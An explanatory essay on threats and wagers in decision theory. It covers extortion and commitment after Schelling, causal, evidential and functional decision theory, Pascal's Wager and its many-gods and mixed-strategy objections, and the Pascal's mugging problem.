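# Threats and wagers as reasons to act in decision theory

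## Bets and threats: the terms and a first example

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from each choice. Part of the field concerns arguments for doing something because of what may happen otherwise. Some of these arguments rest on the odds alone. For example, a householder buys fire insurance because the premium is small, a fire would be ruinous, and fires are common enough. Other arguments rest on what another agent will do, as when a kidnapper will kill the hostage if the family does not pay, or a state will answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. The two kinds are easy to confuse because a single table of payoffs can describe either.

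Suppose there is a probability *p* that a storm will strike. If it does, it will cost you 1,000, unless you have already paid 100 for complete protection. Now suppose instead that an extortionist says he will do 1,000 worth of damage to your house unless you pay him 100, and you put the probability that he means it at *p*.

| | Harm follows if you do not pay (probability *p*) | No harm follows either way (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
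|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Do not pay | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000*p* |

The last column gives the *expected utility* of each act, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* illustrates the rule with a coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5 and declining it is worth 0, so someone who values every dollar alike should take it. In the storm case, the same rule favours paying whenever 1,000*p* is more than 100, which means whenever *p* exceeds 0.1. If the chance of a storm is 5%, going without protection costs 50 on average, so the rule favours not paying. If the chance is 20%, going without costs 200 on average, so the rule favours paying.

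The same calculation applies to the extortionist. If he is more than 10% likely to do what he says, paying him has the higher expected utility.

But the table has no column for the case in which nobody threatens you. The extortionist could have approached someone else or no one, and he may have picked you because he expected you to pay. A storm's chance of hitting your house, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether you would buy protection. This is the difference between a *wager argument*, which holds that an act is right because its expected utility is highest, with the odds taken as given, and a *threat argument*, which holds that an act is right because some agent will do harm otherwise. In a threat argument, the odds may depend on how people expect you to respond.

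It therefore matters whether you are choosing an *act* or a *policy*. An act is what you do at the door today, and a policy is a rule for how to respond in every situation of that kind. The distinction makes no difference with storms, because a rule of paying whenever *p* exceeds 0.1 doesn't cause more of them, but a rule of paying extortionists may well attract more extortionists. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make demands, whereas a reputation for striking bargains mostly attracts people who want to trade.

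Anyone who calculates expected utility should correct the table by adding those later costs to the cost of paying. But this correction covers only future extortionists. The man already at the door formed his view of you before you chose, and it is much less clear how a calculation about today's act should account for that.

### Threats, offers and promises

In *Coercion*, Kiener defines a *threat* as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an *offer* as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Philosophers call the point of comparison the *baseline*, meaning what would have happened without the proposal. The firm that sells storm protection makes you an offer, because without the firm you would have faced the storm unprotected. The extortionist threatens you, because without him you would have kept your 1,000 and your 100. In his 1969 article on coercion, Robert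 Nozick distinguished the course of events that one would normally expect from the course that morality requires. The two agree in the case of the man at the door. When they differ, philosophers dispute which should serve as the baseline.

Without a baseline, we cannot distinguish extortion from trade by their payoffs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that an extortionist and his target are in effect bargaining over a price for not doing the harm, and that both, like a buyer and a seller, prefer some price to the worst outcome.

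In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) uses the word "threat" more narrowly. His threatener declares that if the other party acts in a certain way, he will do something that he would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police usually has good reason to call them, and Schelling would rather describe that as a *warning*, because it passes on true information about what the speaker wants. Saying that he will shoot the trespasser is a threat, because few people would want to go through with it. On this usage, the man at the door makes a threat if breaking your windows would bring him only trouble, and gives a warning if he likes breaking windows.

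A *promise* also ties one's later conduct to what someone else does, but the other party welcomes it, and can usually hold the promiser to it or let him off. Schelling observes that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. If I promise you more than I needed to and you do as I ask, I have wasted the excess. If I threaten far more than I needed to and you do as I ask, I lose nothing by the excess, because I never have to carry out the threat. A person can therefore make very large threats with little loss to himself.

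Most threats also contain a promise. In one of Schelling's examples, the target gets 5 if the threatener leaves him alone, 1 if he defies the threat and suffers for it, 4 if he complies and is spared, and 0 if he complies and suffers anyway. A threat to punish defiance won't make him comply by itself, because he has no assurance of being spared and 1 is better than 0. Compliance becomes worth 4 only when the threatener also promises to spare him. Similarly, paying the extortionist 100 at the door gains nothing unless he then goes away, and the table of payoffs assumed that he would.

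### Commitment, and the threatener's own sum

A threatener also has a problem if the target refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She says that she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. As at the door, Bob's possible loss is ten times the price. If he refuses, *carrying out* the threat, which means doing the harm after the target has refused, would cost Alice $500 and earn her nothing. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture on the logic of ultimatums, Ellsberg (1968) identified this as a reason that threats in general are inherently implausible. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so he must find some way to make it believable.

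The usual way is *commitment*, which means fixing one's later conduct in advance so that one will follow through even when doing so is no longer worthwhile. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would walk away, and the seller can see this. Alice could similarly arrange to lose more by backing down, through a forfeited bet or a ruined reputation, than the $500 it costs to press the button. She would then prefer to press it. With a smaller penalty, she would still prefer to back down, and Bob could ignore the threat.

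A threat's effectiveness doesn't depend much on whether carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling imagines someone who threatens to blow his brains out onto your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. If you know he has arranged to have no choice but to do it if you refuse, you will give him the toast, just as you would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at you.

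Whether a threat is worth making depends on how likely the target is to refuse. Suppose Alice is committed to pressing the button if Bob refuses, and she thinks he will refuse with probability *r*. She gains $1,000 with probability 1 − *r* and loses $500 with probability *r*. The threat is therefore worth making only if 1,000(1 − *r*) is more than 500*r*, that is, if *r* is below two-thirds.

Schelling also considers a threatener who commits himself only to a chance of doing harm. Compared with paying, the target gains one unit if he refuses and escapes punishment, and loses *X* units if he refuses and is punished. Schelling shows that the threat works if the chance of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). At the door the unit is 100 and *X* is 9, since losing 1,000 is 900 worse than paying 100. The threshold is therefore 1/10, the same as in the storm case. But Schelling's threatener chooses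 the probability of punishment, whereas nobody chooses the probability of a storm. Because a failed threat leaves him worse off, he does best to set the probability barely above the level at which the target will pay. An extortionist who can adjust his threat like this will make sure the target's calculation favours paying.

Targets can commit themselves too, by making themselves hard to reach, taking a step before anyone forbids it, or gaining a reputation for stubbornness. In Schelling's account, they must do this before the threatener has bound himself. Being out of town when the message arrives doesn't help a target if the threatener is already bound to act if he gets no reply.

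### Three ways to evaluate a choice

What should a target do if she faces an extortionist and has made no prior commitment? Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate the expected utility of an act that someone else has predicted, and they often test their views on a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which you and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. You and your twin cannot communicate, but you know that you both reason the same way.

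*Causal decision theory* is the view that you should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Your choice has no effect on your twin, and whatever she does, you get $1,000 more by defecting. So you defect, she defects for the same reason, and each of you leaves with $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that you should choose the act you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. Learning that you had cooperated would be excellent news, because it would mean your twin had cooperated too, so you cooperate.

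Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* also favours cooperating, but for a different reason. On this view, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. You and your twin are running the same procedure, so you ask which output would turn out best. The closely related *updateless* and *timeless* decision theories share this general approach.

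Evidential and functional decision theorists disagree about whether a mere correlation should affect a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential decision theorist, on the standard reading, refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, since the lesion does not depend on her reasoning. A predictor's actions do depend on it, because the predictor builds a model of how she reasons and acts on what the model does. An extortionist who has studied his target responds to her reasoning in the same way, whereas the storm, like the lesion, does not.

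Yudkowsky and Soares add a test that even a causal decision theorist should recognise. She will gladly accept a binding commitment offered before the predictor has made a prediction, because it will change what the predictor does, but she will see no point in one that is supposed to protect her from the lesion. By the same reasoning, she would want to commit to not paying extortionists before any of them had predicted how she would respond. Once an extortionist has arrived, she treats his arrival as settled, and she pays if the threat is credible enough and paying will not attract too many others. An evidential decision theorist may also pay, since refusing would not be evidence that he never came. A functional decision theorist asks what would have happened if her way of reasoning led to refusal. If the extortionist predicts well, he might have stayed away.

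Defenders of causal decision theory reply that such puzzles reward irrational people, and that doing badly in them is no fault in a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides, and that this is fair. The defenders' reply has some force in puzzles with strange benefactors, but it seems weaker against extortion, where predicting who will pay is part of the extortionist's trade.

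### Four positions

The simplest position is to act on expected value, regardless of where the probabilities come from. Someone who holds it pays for storm protection and pays the extortionist whenever *p* exceeds 0.1, after allowing for any further demands that paying will encourage. Pascal's argument for wagering on God has this form, with an infinite reward in place of the 1,000.

Other writers want to limit the weight of tiny chances. If *p* is one in a trillion, paying 100 is still a good bet so long as the possible loss is more than 100 trillion, and a stranger can always name a larger loss. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for a small sum and backs the request with a very improbable claim about an enormous finite outcome. A limit on tiny chances would apply equally to an improbable storm and an improbable mugger. It would not change the original example, where *p* is 0.2.

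A third answer is to refuse threats as a policy, even when giving in looks better in the case at hand. People who take this view can still use the usual expected-value calculation to decide whether to buy storm protection, but they have trouble saying which cases are threats. The forum post *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal’s wager* suggests that a god who threatens unbelievers with hell is an extortionist whom one should ignore even if he exists. One commenter replies that eternal torment would outweigh every other consideration whether or not it came as a threat.

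Finally, Bob might conclude that the threat is empty because Alice has not bound herself to carry it out and will not spend $500 on pressing a button that can no longer earn her anything. The probability in his table then falls towards zero, and the ordinary calculation favours keeping his money. This answer needs no special rule about threats, but Bob has to be right about Alice, and he would have to make a new judgment about the next person with a button.

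## Acting on the expected value: Pascal's Wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal set out the best-known wager argument in a note for *Pensées*, a book he never finished. Pascal grants that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but argues that you should live as a believer anyway because that is the best bet open to you. Hájek's *Pascal's Wager*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies three main arguments in the note, and the later ones make up for weaknesses in the earlier ones.

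### Pascal's three arguments

Pascal compares the question of whether God exists to a coin that will land heads or tails at an infinite distance from us. A sceptic replies that the sensible choice is not to bet. Pascal answers that nobody has this option, because everyone lives either as a believer or as an unbeliever, and anyone who puts off the decision is living as an unbeliever in the meantime.

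Pascal then argues from *dominance*. One act dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in at least one case. He writes of wagering that God exists, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." He starts by supposing that if there is no God, believers and unbelievers end up equally well off. If there is a God, believers gain everything and unbelievers end in misery.

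This argument needs no probabilities, which suits a question that reason gives us no basis for answering. But it gives no reason to believe to someone who is certain that there is no God. It also assumes that believing requires giving up nothing. The sceptic objects that he may be wagering too much, since a religious life means giving up some pleasures, and he would lose them whether or not God exists.

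Pascal answers by calculating whether the bet is worth the stake. He supposes that God is as likely to exist as not, and that you stake one life. If the prize were two lives, a half chance of winning it would be worth one life, the same as your stake, so you could reasonably bet or not. If the prize were three lives, the chance would be worth one and a half lives, and you would be foolish to refuse. Pascal takes the actual prize to be an eternity of happy life, which makes the bet far better still.

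The argument's weak point is its assumption of even odds, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but nobody concludes that it has a half chance of winning. Thomas Morris, who is more sympathetic, imagines someone whose evidence for and against God is balanced. Even so, the argument doesn't address anyone who thinks God's existence is unlikely.

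Pascal's third argument does, and it is the one that philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's Wager". He observes that what a gambler can reasonably stake depends on the proportion between the chances of gain and loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* put this into algebra. Suppose a gamble pays *W* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and you pay *s* to play. You are risking *s* to gain *W* − *s*. The stake is fair when

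*s* / (*W* − *s*) = *p* / (1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *s* = *pW*. This is the expected utility rule again. Now let *W* be infinite. Then *pW* is infinite too, for any *p* above zero, and every finite stake is worth paying. One chance in a billion does as well as one in two.

### The table, with and without hell

The modern form of the argument requires three finite numbers. Let *f*₁ be the value of a believer's life if God does not exist, *f*₂ the value of what an unbeliever gets if God exists, and *f*₃ the value of an unbeliever's life if God does not exist.

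| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ | *f*₂*p* + *f*₃(1 − *p*), which is finite |

The expected utility of wagering for God is (∞ × *p*) + *f*₁(1 − *p*), which is infinite whatever the finite values are. Wagering for God would therefore have the higher expected utility even if a believer's life were much harder than an unbeliever's.

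Other writers add hell to the wager. *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (Jackson and Rogers, 2019) uses a table in which unbelief has infinite negative value if God exists, and belief and unbelief have the same finite value *f* if God does not.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | *f* | ∞ |
| Do not believe in God | −∞ | *f* | −∞ |

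Pascal's note better fits the table that leaves out hell. The word "hell" does not occur in it. Pascal does say that human nature shuns misery, and some readers, such as Michael Martin, take him to mean infinite misery. But he also writes that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than God's mercy to the elect, which Hájek and Jackson find hard to reconcile with giving hell a value of minus infinity.

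Pascal took hell seriously. In nearby notes, which appear with the wager in *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, he writes that death will leave people either annihilated or unhappy for ever, and he asks whether believers or doubters have more reason to fear hell. He also writes that anyone who tries to instil religion by "force and threats" instils terror instead. So he had the ideas behind the second table but did not base his calculation on them. A more recent paper, *A Thoroughly Modern Wager*, suggests that consistency requires including them, because if heaven is infinitely good, damnation should be infinitely bad for the same sorts of reasons.

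When there are only two acts and two possible states of the world, hell doesn't change which act has the higher expected value, but it makes the argument easier to read as extortion. Nobody would be tempted to read it that way if God offered heaven to believers and left everyone else as they were.

### What the argument assumes

Pascal's third argument has four premises: you cannot decline to choose, the probability that God exists is above zero, salvation has infinite value, and you ought to maximise expected utility.

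The claim that you cannot decline the wager may seem odd, because people can't simply decide to believe. Pascal's sceptic objects that he is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to take holy water and have masses said, as other converts have done, and says that belief will follow as his passions weaken. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, therefore takes the choice to be whether to start a way of life that fosters belief and keep it up until death. You can do that at will, and you can't avoid the choice, because if you don't start, you have taken the other option. Pascal adds that the converts will become honest, humble and grateful, and will find that they have gained even in this life.

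A strict atheist can reject the claim about probability. Zero times infinity is zero on the usual convention, so someone who gives God's existence zero probability has only *f*₁ and *f*₃ to compare, and may well prefer *f*₃. Defenders of the wager answer that assigning zero is dogmatic. Many philosophers hold that a rational person gives a nonzero probability to everything that isn't a contradiction, a requirement called *regularity*. The probability also must not be infinitely small, because an infinitely small chance could cancel out an infinite reward. Pascal seems to have seen this, since he requires the chances of loss to be finite in number.

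Infinite value conflicts with *continuity*, an assumption of standard versions of decision theory. Continuity requires that if you prefer salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing is worth exactly a dollar to you. If salvation is infinitely good, no such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation, however small, is worth more than a dollar, and a zero chance is worth less. A defender of the wager can give up continuity, which Hájek has argued is not a requirement of rationality, or make the reward enormous but finite, like the rewards a mugger promises.

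People often justify maximising expected utility by pointing out that over a long run of bets, your average winnings will tend towards the expected value. This justification is weaker for Pascal's bet, because you make it only once and the possible results are infinitely far apart, although few people see owning only one house as a reason not to insure it.

The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory matters much less here than it does for extortion. If God helps people to believe, then learning that you had wagered for God would be evidence that God exists. An evidential decision theorist would therefore use a higher value of *p* for wagering than for not wagering, while a causal decision theorist would use the same value for both. Since *p* is above zero in every case, both theorists find that wagering for God has infinite expected utility and wagering against has finite expected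 utility.

### Tossing a coin for it

Antony Duff in 1986, and later Hájek, objected that the conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. Suppose you toss a fair coin, and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. The expected utility of this *mixed strategy* is

(½ × ∞) + ½(*f*₂*p* + *f*₃(1 − *p*)) = ∞.

This is the same as the expected utility of wagering for God outright. A die or a lottery ticket would do as well as a coin, but you don't need any device. If you ignore Pascal and go for a beer, there is still some chance that you will end up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. The argument worked for any value of *p* because multiplying infinity by a positive probability leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, every act has infinite expected utility, and the rule recommends none of them over the others.

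Jackson and Rogers imagine two gambles, each for a heaven with the same endless happiness. The first gives you a 0.000001 chance of reaching heaven and the second a 0.999999 chance, and you face annihilation if you miss. You should obviously prefer the second, although both have infinite expected utility. Jackson and Rogers conclude that the objection is "structural" and not "substantive", because it exposes a fault in how the theory handles infinity and gives no reason to be indifferent. That seems right, but defenders of the wager still have to say what should replace the faulty arithmetic.

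George Schlesinger proposed that when several acts have infinite expected utility, we should choose the one with the highest probability of the infinite good. Under this rule, wagering outright beats tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because the coin halves your chance of heaven. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc. Hájek finds it plausible, but notes that Pascal never appeals to it, so adding it makes a different argument.

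Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, tries to do without a new rule. He argues that if your coin lands tails, you are back where you started, so if it was reasonable to toss it the first time, it is reasonable to toss it again, and eventually it will land heads. Robertson replies with a series of dice, the first with four sides, the next with nine, the next with sixteen, and so on. If you wager for God only when a die lands on 1, the chance shrinks so fast with each roll that the probability of your ever wagering is only one half. Easwaran and Monton answer that someone who could roll at uncountably many moments would be certain to succeed, though they admit that nobody could actually do this.

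A more direct repair is to measure salvation with something more discriminating than ∞. Hájek offers several ways of doing so:

- *Surreal numbers*, which the mathematician John Conway devised, include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. If salvation is worth the infinite number ω, a half chance of it is worth ω/2, which is less than ω but still more than any finite number.
- Heavenly and earthly value could be two separate scores, with earthly value serving only to break ties. Wagering outright then has a heavenly score of *p*, and the coin toss has a score of *p*/2.
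- If salvation is a finite pleasure that lasts for ever, we can compare the average value per unit of time over the long run, to which a finite life contributes nothing.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, instead compares two options by the ratio of their advantages over a third, the reference point. If the reference point is a life without salvation, an even chance of salvation scores half as much as certain salvation.

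Hájek doubts that any such repair would have suited Pascal. If salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 would be better and ω² incomparably better. But Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing, and he regarded salvation as the best thing possible. A value that halves when you halve your chances also grows when you add to it, so it seems that no prize can be both impossible to improve and less valuable when it depends on the coin toss. Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. Michael Rota suggests that salvation might be the best thing possible for humans as they are, even if we can conceive of something greater.

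Another way to break the tie between wagering outright and tossing a coin to decide is to give the unbeliever's outcome, hell, a value of minus infinity. The coin toss then has a chance of ∞ and a chance of −∞, so its expected value is undefined and no longer equals that of wagering outright. Hájek has published a version of the wager with these values that appears to be valid. But even a devout person has some chance of lapsing, and if we count that chance, the expected value of wagering outright is undefined too.

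The objection therefore defeats the argument as Pascal wrote it, but not the idea behind it, since any of several repairs makes a higher chance of heaven worth more than a lower one. But Pascal wanted an argument that worked no matter how probable God was, and with these repairs, probabilities matter in comparing infinite prizes and therefore also in comparing gods.

### Other gods

Pascal's table has one column for God, evidently the Christian God. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, shows what happens when the table has one column for a God who saves only Christians and another for a God who saves only Muslims.

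| | A God who saves Christians | A God who saves Muslims | No god | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Believe in Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Believe in neither | finite | finite | finite | finite |

This table does not favour either religion, but it still counts against believing in neither. Jeff Jordan has defended a version of this "ecumenical" conclusion, that one should pick one of the religions and hope it is right. But Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggest that some undiscovered law of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. A god who rewards doubters would have the same effect. If there is any chance of either, unbelief also has infinite expected utility. If the table also includes hells, every row contains both ∞ and −∞, so no row has a defined expected utility.

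The usual reply is that these possibilities aren't equally probable. Duncan accepts this, though he thinks the wager fails in the end. He imagines someone drawing from an urn of a million marbles, of which one is white and the rest are black. You can have a ticket that wins if the marble is black or one that wins if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, you should take the first ticket, and making the prize infinite gives you no reason to change your mind. Any theory that agrees will also let us compare gods by their probability. On such a theory, the mere possibility of a heaven for atheists is not enough to neutralise the wager.

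Duncan takes the value of heaven, *H*, to be as large a finite number as the argument requires. Let *p*c be the probability of a God who saves Christians and *p*s the probability of a god who saves sceptics. He calculates that the expected utility of Christian belief minus that of unbelief is *H*(*p*c − *p*s) plus a sum of earthly values. If *p*c is greater than *p*s and *H* is large enough, the first term outweighs the earthly values, and Christian belief is the better bet.

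Defenders have given various reasons for thinking that it is. Jordan dismisses gods whom no tradition supports. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest hypothesis, and that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, as they do in science. James Franklin observes that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of about 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that they also knew of Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the religions of Greece and Rome. Duncan himself holds that a defender cannot show *p*c to be greater than *p*s, partly because the Gospels contain inconsistencies and were written decades after the events. Pascal had hoped to make this kind of argument, about the evidence for a particular religion, unnecessary.

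Rota accepts that consequence. He addresses his version of the wager only to people who think Christianity at least 50% likely. For them, all the rival gods together can't be more probable than the Christian one. This deals with the objection, but leaves out people who think Christianity improbable, whom Pascal's third argument was meant to reach.

Bartha tries to limit the rivals differently. In a 2012 paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the wager as a series of decisions. You start with some probability for each god, work out how choiceworthy each one looks, adjust the probabilities in proportion, and repeat. Bartha argues that a set of probabilities is acceptable only if this process leaves it unchanged, and shows that some sets meet the condition. This gives Pascal a partial defence, though a critic could fairly object that a god's being worth choosing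 is no evidence that the god exists.

Jackson and Rogers include the rival views in the expected-value calculation. Their fictional agent, Peter, gives a probability of 50% to atheism, 20% to universalism (on which everyone goes to heaven), 10% each to Buddhism and to a view loosely based on Plato, 3% each to Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam, and 1% to Christianity. The views are simplified and the numbers are illustrative. Under each view, followers receive 10 units of happiness a year. Outsiders suffer nothing under universalism, 20 units a year under Islam and Christianity, and 10 under the other views. The rewards last for 100 years under atheism, 10,000 under the Platonic view, 100 trillion under Buddhism, and forever under the rest.

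Jackson and Rogers multiply each reward and punishment by the probability Peter assigns to the corresponding view, then add up the results over longer and longer periods. Atheism has the highest total after a century, and Buddhism has the highest after 100 trillion years. In the long run, only the endless afterlives count, and Peter's options rank as follows.

| What Peter believes | Probability | Yearly suffering for outsiders | Long-run value per year |
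|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 3% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Mormonism | 3% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | 3% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Christianity | 1% | 20 | 0.9 |
| Any of the other four | 10–50% | 0 or 10 | 0.6 |

This method handles both objections. Tossing a coin has less value because it lowers Peter's chance of the reward, and rival gods count only in proportion to their probability. Jackson and Rogers acknowledge that the resulting argument is no longer Pascal's. They want only to show that infinite gains and losses deserve special attention.

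The ranking also depends on how badly each god treats outsiders. Peter thinks Islam, Mormonism and Hinduism are equally probable, and all three offer him the same heaven. Islam comes first only because its hell, in this example, is twice as bad. With a hell of 10 units, it would tie with the other two at 1.5. Peter thinks universalism is far more probable than any of them, but it gives him no reason to convert, because if it is true he will go to heaven anyway.

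### What the table takes as given

If a worse hell makes a religion a better bet, a preacher could make his religion more attractive to Peter by describing a worse punishment, as long as Peter did not find it less probable as a result. Like Schelling's threatener, the preacher would lose little by exaggerating. But under Jackson and Rogers's calculation, Peter has no way to treat a punishment differently when someone has designed it to influence him.

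In his own calculation, Pascal likewise takes it as given that God saves believers and not unbelievers, and asks only what you should do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for all the argument shows, God's treatment of unbelievers may be extremely unjust. Terence Penelhum objects that it would be wrong to deny eternal happiness to honest unbelievers, and that anyone who adopts the belief in order to benefit becomes complicit in that wrong. Philip Quinn replies that if God treats unbelievers justly, there is nothing wrong with giving believers more than they deserve. Their disagreement affects whether you ought to take the bet, all things considered, but it doesn't change the numbers in the table.

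The calculation also does not depend on whether there is anyone behind the rewards. Mougin and Sober's law of nature has the same effect on the expected utilities as a god who prefers atheists. The medieval theologian al-Ghazālī, whom Jackson and Rogers quote, compares a person who makes no preparation for the afterlife to someone who refuses to wear warm clothes in winter and trusts God to keep out the cold. In his view, hell follows from our desires as illness follows from bad food, and is not the result of God's anger. If he is right, avoiding hell is much like buying storm protection. Someone else might think that God created hell only to make people worship. If the two agreed on the probability and severity of the punishment, they would fill in Pascal's table in the same way and reach the same answer.

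## Tiny chances of huge outcomes: Pascal's mugging

Many objections to Pascal's Wager, including the coin toss, depend on the reward being infinite. In a *Pascal's mugging*, the outcome is enormous but finite, so expected value can be calculated as usual. The calculation seems to favour giving your money to any stranger who promises or threatens something large enough.

### Two muggings

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. For his claim to be true, our world would have to be a computer simulation, and the stranger would have to be in touch with someone outside it who has an incomparably larger computer.

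The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. To reach 3↑↑↑↑3, you would build about 3↑↑↑3 towers in sequence, each with as many levels as the value of the tower before it.

Yudkowsky needed a number like this because of *Solomonoff induction*, a formal version of Occam's razor. It halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that this penalty is enough if the stranger mentions only a googol people, which is 10¹⁰⁰. Describing his story in full would surely take more than 332 bits, and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰,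 so the expected number of victims is less than one. If he says a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol zeros, the penalty is enough only if his story takes roughly a googol bits to describe, and it obviously doesn't. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, which is far larger than a googolplex. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

This is a problem even if no mugger ever appears. If there are always more outlandish hypotheses whose stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the sum that gives an act's expected utility does not converge.

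Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents the problem as a dialogue. A robber demands Pascal's wallet, then realises that he has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over the wallet, the mugger will use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair bet, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain from paying is

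(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal values every day equally and isn't averse to risk, so he hands over his wallet. Tossing a coin to decide would be worth half as much to him, 49.5 days, so the coin-toss objection to Pascal's wager doesn't apply here.

| | Yudkowsky's stranger | Bostrom's mugger |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Five dollars | A wallet worth one happy day |
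| What he says he will do | Kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse | Give you 1,000 quadrillion happy days if you pay |
| Chance that it is true | Tiny, but far more than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Who gains or suffers | Strangers | The person who pays |
| Kind of proposal | Threat | Offer |

In 2013 Yudkowsky retold his own case as an offer to save people, which didn't change the arithmetic. He also thought the 1,000 quadrillion days promised in Bostrom's version were too few to cause trouble, since he would put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. At exactly that chance, the promise is worth one expected day, which only matches the value of the wallet, but Bostrom's mugger could promise more.

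### Lowering the probability

Baumann (2009) points out that Bostrom's mugger names the reward only after Pascal has committed to a probability. Baumann proposes lowering the probability as the promised reward grows. Pascal does this earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much money. If the probability halves every time the promised reward doubles, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

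The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that promises of magic differ from promises of money. A man who has 100 livres may well not have 20,000, but a man who can conjure up happy days would use the same magic for a thousand as for a quadrillion. So if you assign some fixed chance to his having unlimited powers, a larger promise shouldn't make you much more doubtful, unless you think he would be less willing to keep it.

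*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to see whether Pascal can protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. He first says that the chance of receiving *x* promised days is 1 in 10⁶(*x* + 1,000), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also supposes that the mugger will promise *x* days with probability 1/2ˣ, which makes the whole proposal worth about a billionth of a day. The mugger replies that, for a promise of *x* days, his boss will supply 2ˣ colleagues who silently promise the same. This cancels the 1/2ˣ, so each possible promise adds nearly the same amount to the total, which grows without limit. The total still grows without limit if every amount is divided by 1,000 quadrillion because the boss is probably fictional.

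Pascal could choose a probability that falls faster still, and that would work until the mugger thought of a more powerful boss. But his only reason for choosing it would be that he didn't want to pay, which doesn't justify a rule about probabilities.

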